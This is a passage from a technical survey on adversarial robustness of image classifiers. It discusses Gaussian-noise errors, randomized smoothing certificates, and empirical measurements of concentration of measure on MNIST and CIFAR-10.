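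The curves also differ from photographs in having exact labels and an unlimited supply, while many ImageNet photographs have several reasonable labels. Training with noise protected the curve network much better than it had protected networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in earlier experiments. Even on the curves, protection became harder at higher resolution. With images of 120 by 120 pixels and the budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, the network trained with noise was 88.52% accurate under attack. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely.

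For networks trained on photographs, nobody has an equivalent of the 500 coefficients. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) came closest for CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. From each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, continuing for 50 directions. The boundary was only slightly further away in the later directions than in the first. The training method affected these distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. On the spheres, by contrast, the error rate largely determined the distance. Each measured distance is only an upper limit, and 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

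## Errors under random noise and how near they lie

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value, produces noisy copies that follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the original image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to these copies, regardless of how photographs in general are distributed. Ford and colleagues used this fact to apply concentration of measure to real images and networks. They count a noisy copy as an error if the network's label differs from the original image's true label, which assumes that the noise never changes what the picture shows.

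### What an error rate in noise implies

Let μ be the share of one image's noisy copies that a network mislabels, with μ below one half. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this is the distance of 0.23 from the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54.

This bound applies to the noisy copies, and the original image may be much further from any error. For example, a network could be right about everything within 5.71 of the original and wrong about everything beyond. The length of the noise hardly varies, so only about 1% of the copies fall beyond that distance. A typical copy is 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the original is 5.71 from one, about 25 times the distance in the formula.

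The formula gives the exact distance from the original image to the error region if the region's boundary is flat, as it is for a half-space. Whether clean images have errors this close therefore depends on the shape of real networks' boundaries, which can be determined only by experiment.

### Why random noise is so much weaker than an attack

Researchers had studied the flat case before Ford and colleagues. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared linear classifiers' robustness to random noise and to adversarial perturbations, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to curved boundaries. They found that to change a label, random noise must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

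The factor √n comes from the geometry of random directions. Suppose an input lies at distance d from a flat boundary. A random direction in n dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√n of each step's length is perpendicular to it. Crossing the boundary along a random line therefore takes a distance of about √n·d, or about 55d for a CIFAR-10 image.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The required length is about √(n/m) times d. With 1% of the dimensions available, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the unrestricted one, but it may still be hard to see.

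They tested this prediction on four networks: one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average required length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. This agreement is evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat near the images.

The evidence is weaker for fully random noise, where m = 1. The theorem for curved boundaries then requires a radius of curvature at least 5n times the distance to the boundary, which is more than 15,000 times that distance for a CIFAR-10 image. Fawzi and colleagues estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices, and their estimates met the theorem's condition only for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so noise may still follow the √n rule on more curved boundaries.

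### Predicted and measured distances

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used an ordinary network and one trained on noisy images. For CIFAR-10, they also used a network trained on adversarial examples. The strength of the training noise varied from image to image, up to σ = 0.4.

For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error should be 2.33 times this σ away. They then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

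Individual images can deviate far from the rule. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, the ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network would classify 38% of the noisy copies as "indri".

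The second experiment started from the noisy copies, to which the inequality applies without any assumption about the boundary. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, these distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows. Making the networks much more robust on noisy images would therefore require a much lower error rate in noise, since rearranging the same number of errors could add little distance. For the typical noisy copy at σ = 0.6 to be more than 5 from an error, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵.

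The experiment on noisy copies directly supports the concentration argument, since it uses real networks and a distribution that is certainly concentrated. The one on clean images supports only the claim that boundaries are roughly flat. In both experiments, the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error, because an attack can miss that error.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

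If the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error are linked, improving one should improve the other. Ford and colleagues found that it did, but training on noise mainly increased the noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise training also helped against attacks, but less than adversarial training did.

They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a standard benchmark of corrupted images. The table shows accuracy averaged over five levels of severity. Shot noise is the grain in photographs taken in poor light.

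| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

On average, adversarial training helped almost as much as the weaker noise training, although the adversarially trained network was not trained on this kind of noise. Both methods worsened performance on fog and contrast.

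Training a network on noisy images does not eliminate its errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another network was trained and tested at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of test images, it mislabelled at least one in a thousand noisy copies. If the decision boundaries are flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

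### Noise as a test of defences

Ford and colleagues proposed that researchers who claim a defence against adversarial examples also test it on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. They tested several published defences for ImageNet this way, including JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences deprive attackers of useful gradients but leave the errors in place. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing on noise would have revealed their failure without any attack.

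A defence can do poorly in random noise and still resist adversarial changes. An adversarially trained network for MNIST resisted small ℓ∞ changes better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Most pixel values in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, so a network that rounds each value to the nearer of the two ignores any change smaller than about one half. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of the values past the threshold, while an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 per value can push none of them past it.

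A good result on a random noise test can also be misleading, because a defender can train the network on the same noise. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found on CIFAR-10 that training with even large random perturbations barely reduced vulnerability to attack and lowered accuracy considerably. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate benefit, but they used a much larger network and all ten classes, whereas Sutton, Zhou and colleagues used small networks that each distinguished two classes.

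### A guarantee from the same half-space

The half-space also gives the defender a guarantee. Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Pal and colleagues used as a comparison, turns accuracy under noise into certified robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

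Suppose a base classifier correctly labels a fraction p of an image's noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker then adds a perturbation of ℓ2 length t to the image before the noise is added.

1. The attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. The correct label wins the vote as long as more than half of the shifted cloud still receives it.
2. The defender knows only p, so the proof considers every region that holds a share p of the original cloud and looks for the one that loses most in the shift. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, this region is a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to the shift.
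3. For a half-space, the share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). It exceeds one half exactly when t is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and no attack of smaller ℓ2 length can change the vote. If the defender also knows that no other label has a share above q, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is the same when q = 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the base classifier, because the base classifier might really be the half-space in step 2.

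Since μ = 1 − p, R equals the distance in Ford's formula. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% under noise, both are 0.23. The formula predicts that the base classifier has an error about 0.23 away if its boundary is flat, while the theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier has no error closer than 0.23, even if the base classifier has one at distance 0.01. For a linear classifier of two classes, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and the nearest error is at exactly this distance.

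Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify ImageNet classifiers:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The base classifier has to learn from noisy images because strong noise produces pictures unlike any photograph. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) stresses that adding noise at test time is also critical for robustness to attacks, which may explain why training on noise alone had such modest effects.

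The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Even if every copy gets the same label, a sample of that size certifies a radius of only about 4σ with 99.9% confidence.

A fixed radius is smaller relative to a larger image, but larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels reduces a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which allows four times the certified radius. Its ℓ2 norm is typically also four times as large, so the radius stays the same relative to the image. Higher resolution therefore need not make classifiers relatively more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks, provided that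 the extra pixels show the same scene in finer detail.

### Other norms

Both the formula and the guarantee apply to ℓ2 distance. A flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from a CIFAR-10 image can be anywhere from 0.0042 to 0.23 away in ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ∞ distance is smallest, about 1/255, if the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values, and largest if it depends on only one. Practical ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255 lie between these extremes, so the error rate under noise is not enough to tell whether an ℓ∞ attack will succeed.

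Different noise does not solve this problem for smoothing. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness at budget ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order √n·ε in nearly all pixel values. The exact figure also depends on the gap between the scores of the two leading labels. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, √n·ε is 1.74, while the full range from black to white is 1. They conclude that on large images such noise hides the useful information. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar result for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and shows that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best dependence on n.

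These results limit one method of proof, but they do not show that ℓ∞-robust classifiers are impossible, because a defender may know more about a base classifier than how often it is correct under noise.

The difference between norms also helps explain a result in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training generally improved accuracy under random perturbations too, often by more than methods designed for that purpose. Training for random perturbations did not produce a comparable improvement in accuracy under attack.

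Part of this asymmetry is true by definition, because a network that withstands every perturbation within a budget also withstands the random ones. The rest follows from geometry. Noise drawn uniformly from ±8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel value. A flat boundary that depends on many pixel values can be as close as 0.042 in ℓ2 distance, and such noise will still cross it less than 1% of the time. An attacker with the same ℓ∞ budget can move the image by up to 1.74, about 40 times as far. A network can therefore pass a test with random perturbations almost perfectly and still be easy to attack, even if its boundary is not unusually curved.

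### Other corruptions

The link is also specific to noise-like changes. Fog and low contrast alter an image smoothly over large areas, while Gaussian noise consists largely of fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) separates perturbations by spatial frequency, from slow changes across the image to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to rapid changes and more sensitive to the slowest ones, which fits their drop in accuracy under fog and low contrast.

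Even robustness to noise can fail when the images change slightly. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on the most severe Gaussian noise in the benchmark. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the publicly released files, which differ only by JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested a wider range of perturbations, including blur and rotations, in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. This contradicts the broad claim that the two fields study one problem, but not the narrower link with Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues support with a geometric argument and measurements.

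A more recent experiment also suggests that Gaussian noise differs from more natural image alterations. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with random noise in their internal activations, patterned on the network's responses to altered images. Patterns based on Gaussian noise gave about as much protection against attacks as patterns based on the attacks themselves, though slightly less in some tests. Patterns based on more natural alterations gave less protection, and robustness to one natural alteration mostly did not carry over to others.

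### Boundaries that are not flat

Sutton and colleagues also checked flatness. For each image, they took the smallest successful attack their search could find, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to several times as long. In their two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, about 90% of test images were vulnerable to the attack. Random perturbations up to five times as long as the attack fooled the network at least once on only 2.6% of these vulnerable images.

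They explain this resistance to noise with a flat boundary. If the random perturbations are up to k times as long as the shortest path to the boundary, each one crosses it with probability at most

½ · (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2)

For k = 10 and n = 3,072, this is about one in ten million, so the chance that any of 2,000 perturbations succeeds is at most 0.02%. Yet at ten times the length of the attack, random perturbations fooled the network at least once on 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, where success should be practically impossible according to the formula, they fooled one network at least once on 2.5% of vulnerable images and another on 1.4%.

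Random noise was therefore much less effective than an attack, but it caused more errors than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. One explanation is that the search missed nearer errors. It would have to overestimate the distance by only about 60% on CIFAR-10, but by a factor of about ten for the few ImageNet images concerned. The other explanation is that the boundary bends towards the image on several sides, which gives noise more ways to cross it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

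Sutton and colleagues also show in theory that errors under random noise can be too rare to detect. They place two classes in balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart and separate them with a flat boundary. As the dimension grows, the classifier becomes almost perfectly accurate and random perturbations of a fixed length almost never cause an error, yet nearly every point has an adversarial example little more than 0.05 away. To measure an error rate here, an experimenter would have to lengthen the noise as the dimension rises, as happens when σ is fixed.

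### Explanation or restatement

Ford and colleagues call adversarial examples "a natural consequence of test error in noise". For noisy images this is a theorem, since a classifier that errs on 1% of them must have errors close to most of them. For clean images, "consequence" is too strong. If a boundary is flat, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error both measure the boundary's position, so either can be calculated from the other, but neither is the cause.

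The relation still rules out some explanations. Fawzi and colleagues and Ford and colleagues showed that a single flat boundary is enough for small attacks to succeed where much larger random noise fails. This contrast therefore doesn't require the scattered pockets of error that researchers had suspected. Researchers have yet to explain why the boundary is so close to the image, or equivalently why networks fail in noise through which people can still recognise the picture.

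The error-based theorems for the distribution of photographs do not apply to a network that labels every clean photograph correctly. Such a network may still mislabel some noisy copies, however, and most noisy copies then lie near an error. To escape this version of the argument, a defender needs a network that also labels almost all noisy copies correctly.

But the concentration here comes from the added noise. The inequality would also apply to noisy copies of images from a dataset that is not concentrated, such as the uniformly grey images. The results of Ford and colleagues are therefore compatible with photographs being either highly or barely concentrated, and they set no limit on how robust a classifier can be on clean photographs.

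## Measuring concentration in image datasets

Whether clean photographs are concentrated depends on how slowly a set of them can grow. Researchers measure this with h(r, ε), the smallest probability that a set's ε-expansion can have if the set has a probability of at least r (usually written α). In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues presented a way to estimate h from a sample of images in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, this was the first such method. Gilmer and colleagues had previously measured only the average ℓ2 distance from MNIST digits to one half-space.

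### Why the search covers only simple sets

Concentration cannot be measured by simply replacing probabilities with shares of the sample and searching through all possible sets, because this gives the same answer for every dataset. For any share r of the sampled images, one possible set consists of those points alone. Images in a sample are almost always further apart than ε, so the set's expansion contains no other sampled image, and the set appears not to grow.

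Highly concentrated data would pass the same test. Random points from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the dimension of an MNIST digit, are typically about 40 apart in ℓ2. A set consisting of 1% of the sample points would therefore still contain only 1% of the sample after an expansion of 2.33, although by the isoperimetric inequality any set with 1% of the probability must grow to at least half. The inequality isn't violated, because a finite set of points has zero probability of containing a new data point.

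The search therefore has to keep to a family of sets so simple that a sample measures all of them accurately at once. Let the complexity penalty φ(m, δ) be an upper limit on the chance that, in a sample of m images, some set in the family has a sample share that differs from its true probability by δ or more. Let φ_ε be the same limit for the expansions of these sets. If h_G is the smallest expansion within the family and ĥ_G is its estimate from the sample, then

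h_G(r − δ, ε) − δ ≤ ĥ_G(r, ε) ≤ h_G(r + δ, ε) + δ

with probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε).

Both penalties have to be small, but a family of simple sets can have complicated expansions. Theorists know a penalty for sets defined by a neural network, but not for the expansions of those sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets anyway and found a large gap between the results on training images and on new ones.

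A fixed family may not contain the slowest-growing set, so the family has to become richer as the sample grows. Let T be the number of simple shapes that make up each set. The convergence theorem says that the estimate tends to the true h(r, ε) with probability 1 if

1. both penalties shrink so fast that their sums over all T are finite,
2. the margin δ shrinks to zero,
3. the family comes arbitrarily close to the best possible set as T grows, and
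4. h does not jump at the chosen r.

For the shapes that Mahloujifar and colleagues used, the penalty is roughly

8 · exp( nT·ln T·ln m − mδ²/128 )

With δ = 1/T and m = T⁴, the subtracted term is T²/128. It eventually outgrows the other term, which is proportional to T·(ln T)², so a sample size that grows like T⁴ is enough for convergence.

However, this formula requires around 600 billion images to guarantee a margin of five percentage points for 40 shapes on CIFAR-10, and the dataset has 60,000. The practical safeguard is to measure the chosen set again on images that the search did not use. With 10,000 new images, the estimated probability of one fixed set has a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

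### Balls and rectangles

For ℓ2 distance, the family consists of unions of T balls. Expanding a ball by ε gives another ball, so the expanded set is still in the family. For ℓ∞, Mahloujifar and colleagues used everything outside T hyperrectangles, each of which specifies a range for every pixel value. Expanding such a region shrinks the hyperrectangles.

Even within these families, finding the best set is too hard to do exactly. The ℓ∞ search uses a shortcut:

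1. Rank the training images by their distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded parts of the space come first.
2. Take the most crowded share q of the images, sort them into T clusters, and enclose each cluster in a rectangle.
3. Enlarge every rectangle by ε on all sides. The error region is everything outside the enlarged rectangles.
4. Adjust q until the error region holds at least a share r of the images. The adversarial risk is then at most the share of images outside the original rectangles.

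An error region close to a dense cluster would soon cover the whole cluster as it expanded. The ℓ2 search places balls one at a time, each centred on a training image, and always chooses the ball whose expansion adds the fewest images.

On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ∞ region held 5.9% of the test images, and expanding it by 8/255 raised that share to 18.1%. The ℓ2 regions grew much less. The table compares them with half-spaces from the method of Gilmer and colleagues, and each entry gives the share of test images before and after expansion.

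| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Half-space | Union of balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% |

By contrast, in Gaussian data of roughly the same overall size, with σ = 0.5 in every direction, any region with 5.1% of the probability grows to at least 63% at a budget of 0.98. Photographs probably differ because they vary far more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others. A region at the far end of a direction with high variation has few images close to it.

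### What a slow-growing set proves

The CIFAR-10 region grows to 18.1%, so the smallest possible expansion is at most 18.1%, and intrinsic robustness at this risk and budget is at least about 82%. A better search could only raise this figure. Intrinsic robustness is an upper limit on robustness, and the figure is a lower bound on that limit, so it cannot establish that any level of robustness is unattainable. That requires an upper bound on intrinsic robustness, which some researchers have sought by modelling images with a generator.

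In 2018, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that misclassified 1.2% of digits, and 10.7% under an ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.3. Mahloujifar and colleagues later found a region about the same size as the network's original error set that grew to only 8.3% under the same budget, and they concluded that the network was close to the intrinsic limit. That did not follow, because their result gave only an upper bound on the limit, and another region might grow more slowly. Two years later, two of the same researchers and a new co-author found one that grows to only 1.75%.

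Finding a slow-growing region also does not produce a robust classifier, because building the corresponding classifier directly requires knowing the true label of every possible input.

### Half-spaces and much higher estimates

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found the better MNIST region by replacing the balls and rectangles with half-spaces. They chose half-spaces because these grow most slowly for Gaussian data whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance. They also proved that under ℓ2 the same is true of correlated Gaussian data, where the best half-space has its boundary at right angles to the direction of greatest variance.

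Half-spaces also have a simple distance formula. Let a half-space contain every x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a vector of weights, one per pixel value. The ℓp distance from a point outside it to the half-space is

(w·x + b) / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε can change w·x by at most ε times that sum. The ε-expansion is therefore another half-space, with its boundary moved by ε·‖w‖_q, and one can count exactly how many images it contains.

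Images vary widely along a good direction, and the absolute values of its weights have a small sum. If w has length 1, the sum is 1 when all the weight is on one pixel value and about 55 when it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Prescott and colleagues start from the principal components, the directions that best describe the variation in the data. They raise the entries of each one to higher and higher powers, keeping the signs and rescaling to length 1, which gradually moves the weight onto the few largest entries. For each direction, they set b so that the half-space holds a share r of the training images, then keep the half-space that grows least.

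In theory, the number of images needed for a margin of δ is proportional to n·ln n/δ² for half-spaces. For T balls or rectangles, it is T·ln T times as large, or about 150 times for T = 40. On Gaussian data, about 1,000 points were enough to bring the half-space estimate within one percentage point of the true value.

The Gaussian test also showed that the earlier rectangle search could give estimates far above the true value. With 784 independent coordinates, σ = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, a region with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95%. The half-space search found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the best region from the rectangle search grew to 89.8%. For a region with half the probability, the minimum is 84.13%. The half-space search gave 84.18%, while every region the rectangle search found expanded to cover the whole sample.

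The estimates for images changed accordingly. In the next table, r is 1% for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Each entry again gives the share of test images before and after expansion.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Rectangles (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
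| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% | 1.24% → 1.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
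| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lower estimate of intrinsic robustness rose from about 82% to 93.7%. It cannot rise much further, because an expansion is never smaller than the original set, so the smallest expansion of a region with 5.2% of the images must contain between 5.2% and 6.3% of them.

### Errors where people disagree

A half-space can be an odd error region. When nearly all the weight is on a few pixel values, the classifier is wrong about exactly those images in which these values are extreme, whatever the images show. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that h(r, ε) does not depend on labels. Relabeling every image in the dataset at random would not change the estimate.

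The small region that grows slowest can be far from a real classifier's mistakes, most of which occur near the boundary between classes. For two Gaussian classes of equal size, this region is a half-space on the far side of one class, away from the other. If the means are 10σ apart, a half-space with 1% of the probability begins about 7σ from the boundary, among the inputs that are easiest to classify.

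Zhang and Evans therefore allow only error regions in which people's labels show a certain amount of disagreement. Suppose that several people label an image x. Let η_y(x) be the share who choose label y, and let c(x) be the image's official label. The label uncertainty of the image is

1 − η_c(x) + max { η_y(x) : y ≠ c(x) }

where η_c(x) is the share who choose the official label. If 70% of people call an official cat a cat and 25% call it a dog, the score is 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. The label uncertainty of a region is the average score of its images. The new problem is to find the smallest expansion among regions that have a probability of at least r and a label uncertainty of at least γ.

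The human labels came from CIFAR-10H, a 2019 dataset by Joshua Peterson and colleagues that covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also say that about 400 images, or 4%, score above 1.2, which contradicts the 2% figure.) The average score over all test images is below 0.1. The average was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that the leading robust networks of the time misclassified, so Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17.

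They used half of the 10,000 images to search for regions and the other half to test them. The regions were unions of balls for ℓ2 and unions of hypercubes for ℓ∞. The table gives the estimates of intrinsic robustness on the test half for r = 5%.

| Budget | Any region | Label uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
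| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At 8/255, the constraint changes the estimate by 1.4 percentage points, little more than the variation between repeated runs. Zhang and Evans emphasize a higher error rate of about 8%, which matched that of the best robust network of the time. At that error rate, the estimate falls from 90% to about 82%, while the network was 66% accurate under attack.

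Zhang and Evans found 82% with a restricted, step-by-step search, so the true limit on robustness at that error rate may be higher. The exact solution of their problem would be an upper limit for all classifiers whose errors satisfy the constraint. Their description of 82% as the most robustness one can hope for again treats a figure that may be too low as an upper limit. Part of the drop from 90% may also have occurred only because the search did worse under the extra constraint.

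They also suggest that ambiguous images may explain the vulnerability of robust networks more fundamentally than concentration does. Their figures only partly support this. The best network failed on 34% of images under attack. Errors made without any attack account for 8 of those percentage points, concentration for at most 2 more, and the constraint on labels for at most another 8, which leaves at least 16 unexplained.

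Most of the networks' errors are not on ambiguous images either. Since scores are never negative, an average of 0.23 means that at most 23% of the errors can be on images where another label is at least as popular as the official one. Zhang and Evans also had a network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest scores, which raised its accuracy under attack only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

A region can also easily satisfy the constraint without resembling a real network's errors. For example, it passes if a tenth of its images score 1.3 and the rest score 0.05, even if the rest are clear pictures that a network would never get wrong. A stricter rule would need more information about which regions networks can learn. Applying even this rule to other datasets requires many human labels per image, which most datasets lack. Zhang and Evans tried to find the ambiguous images from a network's predictions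 instead, but the results matched human judgements only weakly.

### How much the estimates settle

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is "not the sole reason" why classifiers are vulnerable. They compared their results with Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 12.7% of images without an attack and 53% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255. Their search found a region containing 14.2% of the images, and expanding it by the same budget raised that share to only 29.2%. Prescott and colleagues went further and argued that concentration is not an important factor on these datasets.

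The claim that the data distribution forces errors to be close to nearly every image is false for CIFAR-10, at least for the norm and perturbation budget that Prescott and colleagues tested. The claim requires every region containing 5% of the dataset to cover nearly all of it when expanded by that budget, and they found a region that gains only about one percentage point. One such region is enough to refute the claim, even if no network could learn to confine its errors to it.

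The measured concentration depends on the family of sets searched. Prescott and colleagues divide the possible error into three parts: the family may lack the best set, the sample may be misleading, and the search may miss the best set in the family. A richer family reduces the first kind of error but tends to increase the other two. A poor family or search can only make the data look more concentrated than they are, so neither can exaggerate the evidence against inevitability. The huge differences between the results for rectangles and half-spaces are therefore a reason to distrust the earlier figures, but they do not weaken the conclusion.

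The small sample is a more serious concern, because a search can find a region that happens to grow slowly only on the training images. This happened with the rectangles at 16/255, where the CIFAR-10 region grew to 19.8% on the training images but to 28.8% on the test images. Half-spaces are less prone to this problem, and Prescott and colleagues measured theirs on 30,000 images not used in the search. With that many images, the sampling error for a share of 6.28% is about 0.14 percentage points, and five random splits gave a standard deviation of 0.13.

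All three studies use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. A direct half-space search on 224 by 224 colour images would need about 70 times as many images under the n·ln n rule, and finding the principal components could take over 100,000 times as long.

For ℓ∞, a simple argument avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose you shrink each large photograph to 32 by 32 pixels by averaging blocks of 7 by 7. Changing every pixel value by at most ε changes each average by at most ε. Any error region for the small images has a matching region for the large ones, made up of every photograph whose shrunken copy falls in the small region. The two regions have the same probability, and the large one expands no faster than the small one. Higher resolution therefore cannot make the same scenes more concentrated at a fixed ℓ∞ distance ε, and a search on shrunken ImageNet photographs would give a valid estimate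 for the originals. The argument does not give the value of that estimate, which may differ from CIFAR-10's because ImageNet has different scenes and many more classes.

The estimates also don't test the label-based theorems, because those depend on how compact the classes are. Pal and colleagues suggest that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are localized, which can be true whether concentration is high or low.

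Trained networks do much worse than the best error region, and low concentration does not explain why. One possible reason is that many of their errors lie outside the data distribution, like those of the network that classified drawings of curves. Such errors have probability zero, so they add nothing to the ordinary risk, but they can be close to many images and raise the adversarial risk. Because h(r, ε) is only the smallest adversarial risk possible at a given error rate, measuring it does not limit how much adversarial risk these errors can add.

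## Limits computed from image generators

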